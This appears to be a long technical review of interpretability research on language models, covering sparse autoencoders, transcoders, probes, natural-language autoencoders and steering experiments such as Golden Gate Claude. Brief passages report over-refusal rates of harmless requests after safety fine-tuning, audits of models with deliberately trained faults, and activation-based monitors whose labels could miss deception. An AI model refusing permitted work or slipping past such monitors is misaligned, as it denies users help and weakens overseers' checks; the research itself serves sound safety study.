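Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus write descriptions of 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, then use the descriptions to predict activations on new text. The predictions were significantly better for the latents. The model also rated how well activating passages matched a description, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. For four latents with fairly simple meanings, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the strongest activations all matched well, but weaker ones matched less well. The bridge latent, for instance, was weakly active on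 other San Francisco landmarks.

This may be because the model uses a weaker activation to represent less confidence, because the dictionary separated the features imperfectly, or because the label is slightly wrong. Which reason is correct matters for the scaling claim, under which a weak activation should mean less of the same thing. A weak activation on Alcatraz fits that claim if the latent stands for "similar to the Golden Gate Bridge", but not if it stands for the bridge alone.

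A label can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" covers all of its activations, so its recall is high, but it also covers many passages where the unit is inactive, so its precision is low. Checking precision with a large language model took too much compute, so they instead described each latent by a set of short word patterns. In two of their examples, one latent's patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another's had 0.06 and 0.05. The second latent may have had a meaning that word patterns cannot express. They also concluded that many random activations of their latents, especially in GPT-4, did not yet have a single clear meaning.

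For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues gave a model the latent's description and a shuffled list of passages, and asked it to pick out the passages that activated the latent. Latents that were active less often tended to score slightly higher. The difficulty of this test depends on the other passages in the list. Random text would rarely contain the word "stop", so it would not expose a description that was too broad in that way.

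None of these tests fully establishes whether the latent is active every time the concept comes up, which an auditor would need to know. Templeton and colleagues found this harder to measure, because it requires an unbiased collection of texts about the concept. As a basic check, they used the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The bridge latent had the highest average activation in every example. This is encouraging, but these sentences are about as explicit as a text about the bridge can be, so they don't test whether the latent responds to less direct references.

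### From activations to computations

A sparse autoencoder describes what an activation contains, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder replaces a step of the computation. It takes the input *x* to the feed-forward part of a layer and predicts that part's output *y* as a sum over a few latents:

*ŷ* = *c* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *Sx*.

The loss is ‖*y* − *ŷ*‖² plus a sparsity penalty. The last term of *ŷ*, *Sx*, is optional. It maps the input directly to the output, so the latents don't have to represent whatever the layer does linearly.

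In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic extended the idea to all layers at once. In their cross-layer transcoder, a latent takes its input at one layer but can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output of layer 3, for example, is

*ŷ*₃ = *D*₁₃*a*₁ + *D*₂₃*a*₂ + *D*₃₃*a*₃,

where *a*₁ lists the strengths of the latents at layer 1 and *D*₁₃ contains the vectors that they add at layer 3. This is expensive. A model with 32 layers needs 528 such tables of vectors, compared with 32 if each layer has its own transcoder. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

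This lets researchers follow a computation from latent to latent. For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns and rescaling factors fixed. The input to each latent is then an exact sum of contributions from earlier latents, the prompt's tokens and error terms that make up for what the transcoder missed. In one example, the prompt introduces a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" and ends after the first letter of its acronym, so the model has to add "DAG". The graph of these contributions has three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path passes through latents that promote that word's first letter in the right position.

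These sums are linear because the researchers set up the calculation that way, so they are not evidence that the model itself computes linearly. The transcoder might also produce the same output through different intermediate steps, since training rewards it for matching each layer's output, not for matching how the model computes it. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed latents and checked whether others responded as the graph predicted. The responses mostly matched the predictions in broad terms, with some deviations.

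"Circuit Tracing: Revealing Computational Graphs in Language Models" reports cross-layer transcoders with up to 30 million latents for Claude 3.5 Haiku and up to 10 million for an 18-layer test model. When the largest transcoder for the test model replaced all the feed-forward layers, without error terms, the model's top prediction stayed the same on 50% of prompts. This is a harder test than ordinary text, because the prompts were limited to those the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

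### Closed models and open suites

The largest published dictionaries are for models with closed weights, but Google DeepMind and the Qwen team have released smaller ones for models that anyone can download. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the Qwen team's collection.

| Model | Layers | Dictionary size | Active latents per token | What outsiders can use | Main measurements |
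|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | the middle one | 1, 4 and 34 million | under 300 on average | a viewer for latents | at least 65% of the variation in activations rebuilt; label tests |
| GPT-4 | one, five-sixths of the way through | 16 million | a fixed number (top-k) | a viewer; code and dictionaries for GPT-2 small | effect on predictions |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | all (cross-layer transcoder) | 300,000 to 30 million in total | in the hundreds or fewer | code for viewing graphs | graphs for single prompts, checked by changing latents |
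| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | all | 16,000 to 1 million per layer | targets of 10 to 150 | all dictionaries and the models | effect on predictions; label tests |
| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, 1.7B to 35B | all | 32,000 to 128,000 per layer | 50 or 100 | all dictionaries and the models | classification, evaluation and training |

Templeton and colleagues found some abstract latents in Claude 3 Sonnet. One was active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme code, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It was also active on division by zero and other programming errors. Another responded to the name of a function that adds numbers. When they redefined the function to call a second function, the latent was active if the second function added but not if it multiplied. A fixed direction can thus represent a property that takes a lot of computation to work out.

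They also checked whether their latents were copies of neurons. For 82% of a random sample of latents, no neuron in any earlier layer correlated with the latent above 0.3. This doesn't settle the dispute over neurons, because a latent could still correspond to a group of neurons that write similar vectors. The neurons' poor results in the label tests also predate Goodfire's work, which ignores weak firings and treats a neuron's two poles separately.

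The larger a dictionary is, the rarer a concept can be and still get its own latent. Templeton and colleagues tested this with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A concept had about an even chance of getting its own latent if its frequency in the text was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion working latents. Even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all. Combinations of broader latents may represent the other boroughs.

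Gao and colleagues trained their GPT-4 dictionary on 40 billion tokens. Replacing GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions made its predictions about as good as those of a model trained with 10% of the compute. They also collected 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying a text's language or sentiment, and found the latent that did best on each. Scores for several GPT-4 dictionaries improved during training, even though training used no labels, and beat those of individual entries in the residual stream. This supports the reading claim for the properties they tested. But a dictionary has far more latents than the stream has entries, and picking the best from a larger set would raise the score somewhat anyway.

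People outside these companies can look through the viewers, but they can't see the closed models' activations on their own text, train a second dictionary or test whether a latent does what its label suggests. They also depend on the examples the companies chose. But these studies show that the method works on widely used models, at a scale few outsiders could afford.

*Gemma Scope 2* makes independent tests much easier. It includes transcoders and sparse autoencoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, with the autoencoders covering the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream. It also includes larger dictionaries at four depths, with up to a million latents for the residual stream, and versions fine-tuned on chats for the instruction-tuned models. Some configurations have several training runs that differ only in their random starting point, so other researchers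 can check whether a latent appears in more than one run.

*Qwen-Scope* has 14 sets of dictionaries, two for each of seven models. All are for base models, which have not had chat training, except those for Qwen3.5-27B, which are for the instruction-tuned version. The dictionaries are small compared with Claude's. If the frequency rule for Claude also held for Qwen, a dictionary with 64,000 latents would mostly have latents for concepts that occur at least once in several tens of thousands of tokens, and would probably not have one for a specific bridge.

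### Classification and evaluation with Qwen's dictionaries

The Qwen team mainly wanted to know whether dictionaries are useful for developing models. In one test, Deng and colleagues used latents from Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B to detect toxic text in 13 languages. For each language, they took 4,000 labelled examples and ranked the latents by how much more often they were active on toxic texts than on clean ones. They kept at most the top ten in a layer and classified a new text as toxic if any of these was active on any token.

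In English, the best layer of each model reached an F1 score above 0.90. F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1. About 10% of the labelled examples was enough to get 99% of the original performance, averaged over the languages. Nobody had trained these latents to detect toxicity, so this is fairly direct evidence that some directions in the model track it. It doesn't show that dictionaries are the best way to find such directions, and the obvious way to test that is to compare them with a linear probe fitted on the same examples.

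The latents chosen in English also worked well in Russian and French, less well in Arabic and Chinese, and especially badly in Amharic. So the model's representation of toxicity seems to be partly shared between languages and partly specific to each, as far as these dictionaries can separate it.

The team also used latents to compare benchmarks, the standard sets of questions for testing models. A benchmark is redundant if a small random sample of its questions would rank models in the same order as the full set. Measuring this directly means testing many models. Deng and colleagues instead recorded which latents were active on the last token of each question. They then calculated

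(average share of the latents covered by a random sample) × (number of questions ÷ number of distinct latents),

where the average is over samples of every size. This had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the direct measure across 17 benchmarks, using 26 versions of a model from different points in training and with different data.

Some of this correlation could come from benchmark size alone. In a larger benchmark, a given fraction of the questions is a larger sample and ranks models more reliably, and the number of questions per distinct latent also tends to be higher. But size can't be the whole explanation, because SuperGPQA has 26,529 questions and fairly low redundancy, while GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, is more redundant than a benchmark with 3,000 questions.

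Latents can also show how much two benchmarks have in common. MATH, a set of competition problems, activates 63% of the latents that GSM8K does, while GSM8K activates only 10% of the latents that MATH does. Deng and colleagues suggest that a test suite with MATH could leave out GSM8K and lose little, though 37% of GSM8K's latents were missing from MATH. Across 28 pairs of benchmarks, they found a correlation of 0.68 between overlap in latents and similarity in models' scores, or 0.76 after controlling for general ability. But the pairs came from only eight benchmarks, so they amount to fewer than 28 independent tests.

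### Training with Qwen's dictionaries

A third use was to find gaps in safety training data. Deng and colleagues identified latents in layer 30 of Qwen3-8B whose descriptions seemed relevant to safety, and checked which of them the existing examples never activated. They had GPT-4 write prompts based on those descriptions, and kept a prompt only if it activated the intended latent. The new examples covered 99.74% of the target latents. They then fine-tuned the model on 50,000 general examples plus various kinds of safety data:

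| Safety data | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 73.0% | 3.5% | 61.75% |
| 8,000 existing examples | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 synthetic without target latents | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 synthetic for target latents | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 existing examples | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

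Choosing examples by latent raised accuracy by about 6 points, nearly matching the accuracy from a dataset 15 times as large. All of the gain came from refusing fewer harmless requests. Harmful requests succeeded slightly more often than with the other two sets of 8,000 examples. The method seems to have taught the model to distinguish harmful from harmless requests better, but it did not make the model harder to attack.

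The fourth application concerned a rare fault in which a model suddenly switches to the wrong language. Deng and colleagues found latents that were much more active in one language than in others. During fine-tuning, they added a term to the loss for each of these latents,

ReLU(*s* − α),

where *s* is the latent's value before the activation rule and α is its usual average in the language of the text. The term is zero unless the latent is more active than usual. In Qwen3-1.7B, with the larger of two training sets, unwanted switches to Chinese fell from 0.81% of responses to 0.22%, and switches to Korean from 0.36% to zero. In Qwen3-8B the effect on Chinese was smaller, from 0.96% to 0.66%. Deng and colleagues say that the method preserves general ability, but the results for the 8B model were mixed. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it gained 2.4 points on a coding test and lost 2.1 on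 a test of general knowledge and 2.9 on one of common sense.

This approach would not work for endless repetition, where a model gets stuck in a loop. The latents active in such loops were also active when the model repeated a user's question on request or copied out multiple-choice answers. The label "endless repetition" would have been too narrow, and suppressing them could have damaged normal behaviour.

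An earlier attempt to use latents to generate better answers had failed, because amplifying them could not make the model reason correctly through several steps and could make its text less fluent. Deng and colleagues instead used latents to produce bad examples. In reinforcement learning, a model generates several answers to each prompt and learns from their scores. Ordinary answers seldom contain endless loops, so the model has few chances to learn to avoid them. Deng and colleagues amplified the repetition latents in one answer from each group, so that training regularly included a loop with a low score. In three Qwen3 models, repetition fell much faster and further than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Compared with the models before this training, scores on a multilingual mathematics test rose by 2.3 to 5.8 points, but scores for following instructions fell by 0.7 to 2.1.

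## What the dictionaries miss and how stable their units are

Rebuilding a model's activations accurately from a few latents is not enough to show that a dictionary has found the model's own features. The part of the activations that the dictionary leaves out would also have to have little effect on the model, and other dictionaries that rebuild the activations equally well would have to contain the same latents. Researchers have tested both conditions, and current dictionaries meet neither fully.

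### The cost of reconstruction error

The usual test replaces a model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. The same result can look very good or rather bad, depending on the scale. With one dictionary from Gao and colleagues, GPT-4 predicted only as well as a model trained with 10% of the compute, but that dictionary scored 98.2% on a more common scale.

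The common scale compares the increase in loss from using the dictionary's rebuilt activations with the increase from setting all the activations to zero. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 12.0 with zeroed activations and 2.2 with rebuilt ones. The dictionary then recovers 9.8 of the 10 points, or 98%. But zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a poor dictionary scores well, and a rise in loss from 2.0 to 2.2 can cancel a large part of what training achieved.

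Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but perhaps not to zero. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the error of their GPT-4 dictionaries as a sum of two terms. One shrinks as the number of latents grows. The other depends only on *k*, the number of active latents, and for *k* = 128 it is

exp(−1.32 − 0.085 × log 128) ≈ 0.18.

If the formula holds for dictionaries larger than those the researchers trained, even a dictionary of unlimited size would miss about 18% of the variation in the activations. The researchers suggested that activations might contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise.

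Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this missing part in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. For dictionaries trained on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, they fitted a linear map to predict the error vector *h* − *ĥ* from the activation *h*. If a dictionary has no latent for formality, for example, the error will include each activation's formality component, which a linear map can recover. The maps predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error vectors, depending on the dictionary. Much of the missing part is therefore something a larger dictionary could still learn.

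The rest, which they call nonlinear error, by contrast stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as the dictionaries grew, provided the number of active latents stayed the same. A new autoencoder trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of it unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error, and the latents of the first were slightly harder to interpret. Both kinds of error worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

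"Nonlinear" here means only that the error is not a linear function of the activation. Such an error does not show that the model represents features nonlinearly, because an encoder that switches on the wrong latents would also produce it. Engels and colleagues tested that explanation by keeping the dictionary and using a slower, more accurate method to choose the latents and their strengths. This reduced the total error by 3–5% but barely changed the nonlinear part. The nonlinear part could still come from a dictionary with the wrong directions or from features that the model does not represent linearly.

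### Good reconstruction from the wrong latents

A dictionary's size affects which latents it contains. A small dictionary might have one latent for San Francisco, while a larger one might have separate latents for the city's bridges, neighbourhoods and sports teams. This is called feature splitting. Neither dictionary is necessarily wrong, but they yield different lists of the model's features. Engels and colleagues note, citing earlier research, that larger dictionaries also contain latents for features that smaller ones miss entirely.

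Absorption is a more serious problem because it makes a latent's label misleading. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes an example from earlier research in which a latent for "starts with the letter L" stays inactive on the word "lion" because a latent for "lion" is active instead.

A small calculation shows why training encourages this. Suppose the model represents "starts with L" as (1, 0) and "lion" as (0, 1), so that the activation on "lion" is (1, 1). A dictionary with those two directions needs two active latents, with strengths that add up to 2. If the "lion" latent instead points along (0.71, 0.71), it can reconstruct the activation alone with a strength of 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty, and its "starts with L" latent does not activate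 on "lion".

A latent for deception could mislead an auditor in the same way if it stays inactive on a common type of deception that has its own latent. Yet the model in the "lion" example is perfectly linear. A probe that reads the first entry of the activation gives 1 for every word that starts with L, including "lion". Absorption is therefore a fault of the dictionary, and it can occur even where the linear representation hypothesis is true.

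Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether autoencoders could recover known features from artificial activations. Each activation had 100 dimensions and was a sum of about 20 features drawn from a list of 3,200, so the features combined linearly by construction. They gave four types of autoencoder the correct dictionary size and number of active latents. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four explained about 71% of the variation. But three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of which were among the most common, while the fourth, top-k, recovered 43%.

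This test was probably harder than the real task, so the recovery rates may not apply to large models. By the earlier estimate of interference, 20 active features in 100 dimensions produce noise of about √(20/100) = 0.45 in each reading, compared with 0.16 for 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions. But the task was possible, since top-k recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common. Under the same condition, another type, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200 features and still explained about 67% of the variation.

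### Training again from a different starting point

The true features of a language model are unknown, but researchers can check whether a second training run produces the same latents. Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on a feed-forward layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and varied only the random starting weights. An algorithm then paired each latent with one in the other dictionary to make the pairs as similar as possible, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

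By this standard, 42% of the latents were shared. For a dictionary of 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Across nine runs on the small model, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret, such as one that was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single dictionary can therefore miss features that another run would have found.

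In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 top-k autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent from one run had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. About half the latents were stable, with a match in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%.

Removing the unstable latents damaged reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable latents were also more often about surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

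The unstable latents changed from run to run, but together they spanned much the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features each had their own direction and 20 shared a single plane. The autoencoders found the 80 in almost every run, but each of the 20 in only about a quarter of the runs. An autoencoder can describe a crowded plane with many sets of directions, and the random start affects which set it learns. For such features, the reproducible unit is a plane or larger subspace rather than a direction, which counts against the one-dimension claim but not against linearity in the looser sense. The researchers caution that some unstable latents may have other causes.

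Stability also depends on the type of autoencoder. These are their results for GPT-2 at similar levels of sparsity:

| Type of autoencoder | Variation explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on strengths | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Top-k for several values of *k* at once | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| Top-k | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

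In this comparison, dictionaries that reconstructed the activations better had less reproducible latents. So choosing the method with the lowest reconstruction error could mean choosing the one whose latents depend most on chance.

More training makes dictionaries more stable, but only up to a point. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of dictionary on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of the latents closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Yet at 50 million tokens, the dictionary's reconstruction was already about as good as the reference's. In the GPT-2 study, the share of unstable latents fell early in training but levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

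Ghosh and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, dictionaries trained on different amounts of data will eventually agree. Two of the conditions are that only one set of features, ignoring their order, gives the lowest possible loss, and that training finds that set. The experiments on random starts suggest that at least one of these two conditions fails in practice.

### Dictionaries for random networks

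If a method finds meaningful features in a network that has learned nothing, its success on a trained network is hard to interpret. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). A language model then described 100 latents from each dictionary and used the descriptions to predict which tokens activated them.

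The scores were often similar for trained and random models, especially at the larger sizes. They fell to about chance only in a control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared. In an untrained copy of the largest model, one latent was most active on "Fest", as in "Comic Fest". Such a latent is easy to describe, but it only identifies a token.

Random networks can have describable latents because they preserve structure that is already in the text. If the input to a layer is a sum of a few feature vectors, multiplying it by a random matrix gives a sum of new vectors, one for each of the same features. The nonlinear steps complicate this, but simulations by Heap and colleagues suggest that much of the structure survives them.

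The trained models did differ in that their later-layer latents responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while those of the random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score for the descriptions doesn't prove that dictionaries find more in trained models. Stability is a better test. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a random copy of GPT-2, most of the stable latents disappeared, although the descriptions could still score well.

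Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained model and made parts of the autoencoder random. On Gemma-2-2B, they froze either the encoder or the decoder vectors at random values, or let the decoder vectors move only slightly. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained dictionaries. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for identifying concepts from single latents or small sets of them, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing one fact without affecting others.

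The results for the version with limited movement are less surprising than they look, because it still had plenty of room to learn. Each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, but it could still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only 0.02. The encoder could also change without restriction. The results still show that the standard tests barely distinguish a full dictionary from a heavily restricted one.

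### Linear probes against dictionaries

Another test of dictionaries is whether they outperform simpler tools on practical tasks. *Qwen-Scope* used latents to detect toxic text but did not make this comparison. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made it in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they chose up to 128 latents whose average strengths differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared this with logistic regression and four other standard methods applied directly to the activations of Gemma-2-9B.

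Probes on latents did worse on average than plain logistic regression in each of four difficult conditions: very small training sets, unequal classes, wrong labels, and test examples that differed from the training examples. The researchers tested these conditions because dictionaries might help most when data are poor, since each latent already stands for a plausible concept. With ordinary data, probes on latents beat the alternatives on only 2.2% of the tasks.

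One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A latent described as "mentions of living rooms" separated the English examples almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. On French translations it scored 0.64, and it was not active on the French phrase. The label was accurate for English but did not indicate that the latent was mostly limited to that language.

The dictionaries' measured advantage also depends on the probes they are compared with. Earlier work at Anthropic found a small advantage for dictionaries when probes could use every token of a text instead of only the last. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 tasks, the dictionaries' success rate rose to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once they also let the ordinary probes combine information from several tokens.

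In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes built on latents were worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, particularly on types of prompt that were not in the training examples. Simpler methods also did better than dictionaries on AxBench, a benchmark for steering and concept detection.

These comparisons are evidence against the dictionaries, but if anything they support the claim that concepts can be read out linearly. Logistic regression is itself a linear probe, so whenever it succeeded, a direction carried the information. The dictionary had either lost some of that information or spread it over too many latents. However, a successful probe may combine several of the model's features and need not match any single one.

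### Better training, and searching without labels

One response is that the problem comes from current training methods, which can improve. Matryoshka autoencoders are trained to rebuild each activation several times, first with a small part of the dictionary and then with larger parts. If the smallest part has a latent for "starts with L" but none for "lion", that latent has to be active on "lion" to rebuild the activation well. This reduces the training pressure toward absorption. Google DeepMind used a version of the method for Gemma Scope 2.

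Matryoshka autoencoders are not a complete solution. They were among the methods that recovered only 7–9% of the features in the artificial test. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight types of autoencoder from 2023 and 2024, including Matryoshka, and found a slight improvement in probing that was not statistically significant. Gerasimov and colleagues had more success with stability. They pooled latents from many runs, kept those that reappeared most often and used them as the starting point for a short training run. The resulting dictionaries had many more stable latents and explained nearly as much variation as ordinary ones, but producing them requires several training runs.

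Another response is that probing is the wrong test, because a probe needs a named concept and labelled examples. A dictionary can draw attention to something nobody thought to look for. For instance, one latent in the probing study was active on ungrammatical sentences that a standard collection had labelled as grammatical. A panel of three language models judged that about 25% of the collection's labels were wrong. Logistic regression could also find such errors, but the single latent was much more accurate on the mislabelled sentences, presumably because the regression was trained on the faulty labels.

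Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that its researchers still typically used dictionaries to find what was active in transcripts of worrying behaviour. It said that even a short transcript can produce thousands of active latents, and that many of them concern syntax or particular words. Researchers in its fellowship programme therefore averaged the activations over a whole message before training the dictionary. In one test, a model wrongly answered that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The most active latents in an ordinary dictionary concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active latent in the dictionary trained on averaged activations concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles.

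A judge model chose the averaged latents as the better description of a message 77% of the time. But they were worse for picking out that message from ten, with 74% accuracy compared with 95%, because averaging loses specific words and phrases. Neither kind of dictionary gives the single correct list of what a message contains.

### From latents to sentences

Google DeepMind had already given basic research on feature dictionaries lower priority when it released its dictionaries for Gemma 3. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* acknowledges this and offers the dictionaries as a tool for other researchers. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda described the team's broader shift towards work that it can test on safety problems in today's models.

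Anthropic developed a different kind of autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the list of latents with ordinary text. One copy of a language model, the verbalizer *V*, receives an activation *h* and writes a description of it. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor *R*, reads only that description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards descriptions that make the error

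‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖²

small. This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of texts written by Claude, and then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. The trained versions explained 60–80% of the variation in activations scaled to equal length.

The descriptions helped researchers audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user was a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training examples with translated prompts but untranslated answers. In tests on another model, deliberately trained to have a fault, AI agents using the descriptions found the cause more often than agents with other tools.

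This method avoids several problems with dictionaries. It has no fixed number of units, so units don't have to split or absorb one another, and nobody has to label the latents afterwards. But the descriptions can contain false statements. Given a text about a historical dynasty, for example, the verbalizer might name a king whom the text never mentions. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens instead of trusting single details.

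Both copies are full language models and can translate between activations and text in highly nonlinear ways, so their success is not evidence that the features lie along directions. However, the researchers checked one description with simple vector addition. When Claude was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", they edited the description to refer to a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's own activation. At sufficient strength, this worked about half the time, producing endings such as "a ferocious mouse".

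In December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team was moving away from seeking a complete account of a model's mechanisms, which had proved difficult. It would focus on safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey wrote that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

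## Steering experiments on large models

Steering tests whether a direction affects a model's output, which a probe alone cannot show. The results are mainly evidence about the writing claim, that adding a fixed vector changes one feature without changing the others. Experiments that vary the vector's length are also evidence about the scaling claim, that a longer vector means more of the same feature.

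### The operation

Steering replaces an activation *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + α*d*,

where *d* is a direction and α sets the size of the push. A negative α pushes the opposite way. The weights stay the same, and the model continues its computation from *h*′. The push carries through the residual stream to later layers, and attention can copy its effects to later tokens.

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) introduced a method that needs only one pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracts the activations for one from those for the other to get a steering vector. Adding such vectors to the model's activations shifted its text from negative to positive sentiment and made it less toxic.

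Researchers also choose which tokens to steer and at which layer. Some steer every token, and others steer only the words that describe one option in a question. *Steering Awareness* (2025) steers only the last token of the prompt, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

A value of α is hard to interpret without knowing how large the activations are. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., OpenAI, 2025) gives α relative to the typical size of activations at the steered layer, and Anthropic's emotion study uses a similar scale. If activations there have an average length of 80, a strength of 0.05 means adding a vector of length 4. When *d* is perpendicular to the activation, this turns the activation by about 3 degrees, while a strength of 0.5 turns it by about 27 degrees and makes it 12% longer.

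Even 0.05 is a substantial push, about three times an activation's typical reading along a random direction in 4,096 dimensions.

Steering strengths from different studies are often not comparable. *Steering Awareness* does not rescale its difference-of-means vectors, so the same α changes the activations more for some concepts than for others. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), which steers Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with dictionary latents, sets the strength separately for each model family because the latents' vectors differ in length.

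With a dictionary, researchers can also fix a latent at a chosen value, which they call clamping. If the latent's strength on a token is *f* and they want it to be *c*, they change the activation to

*h*′ = *h* + (*c* − *f*)*d*.

Suppose the latent has a strength of 2 on one token and 0 on the next. Adding 5 units of its direction gives 7 and 5, while clamping it at 5 gives 5 on both tokens. Clamping at 0 removes the latent's contribution wherever it occurs. Subtracting a constant 5 gives −3 and −5, values that the dictionary's ReLU never produces.

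Both methods control the activation precisely but not the output. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the effect of a fixed vector depends on the activation it is applied to and on the computation that follows.

### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known steering experiment used the Golden Gate Bridge latent from the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues clamped the latent at ten times its maximum activation, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge.

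Clamping other latents also changed the model's output. A latent for transport infrastructure, clamped at five times its maximum activation, made the model mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have. Clamping the latent for programming errors at three times its maximum made the model report an error in correct code. Clamping it at minus five times its maximum made the model ignore a real bug and predict the output that the code would have given without the bug.

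These results could have contradicted the labels, because the researchers had labelled the latents from texts where they were active and then steered with them in texts where they were inactive.

Later that week Anthropic opened a steered version to the public for 24 hours. Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, reports that the model brought up the bridge in reply to most questions. Asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. When the software developer Willison (2024) asked it for names for a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate". Anthropic did not say in the announcement how strongly it had steered the public version.

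The demonstration supports the first half of the writing claim, since adding one fixed vector put the intended concept into answers on almost any subject. But ten times the maximum is far outside the latent's normal range, so the result provides little evidence about what the latent does in ordinary use. It is also unclear whether the change fits the scaling claim, because a model that calls itself a bridge may not be showing a stronger form of whatever makes it mention one.

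Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured the effects of steering 29 latents related to social bias and politics, with steering factors from −20 to 20. For all 29, the model's score on a general knowledge test held up reasonably well between −5 and 5 and fell sharply beyond that. Within that range, the latents often had the expected effect. As the factor for "left-wing political ideologies" rose from −5 to 5, the share of anti-immigration answers fell from 25% to nearly zero. A latent for political neutrality raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, where 50% means no preference.

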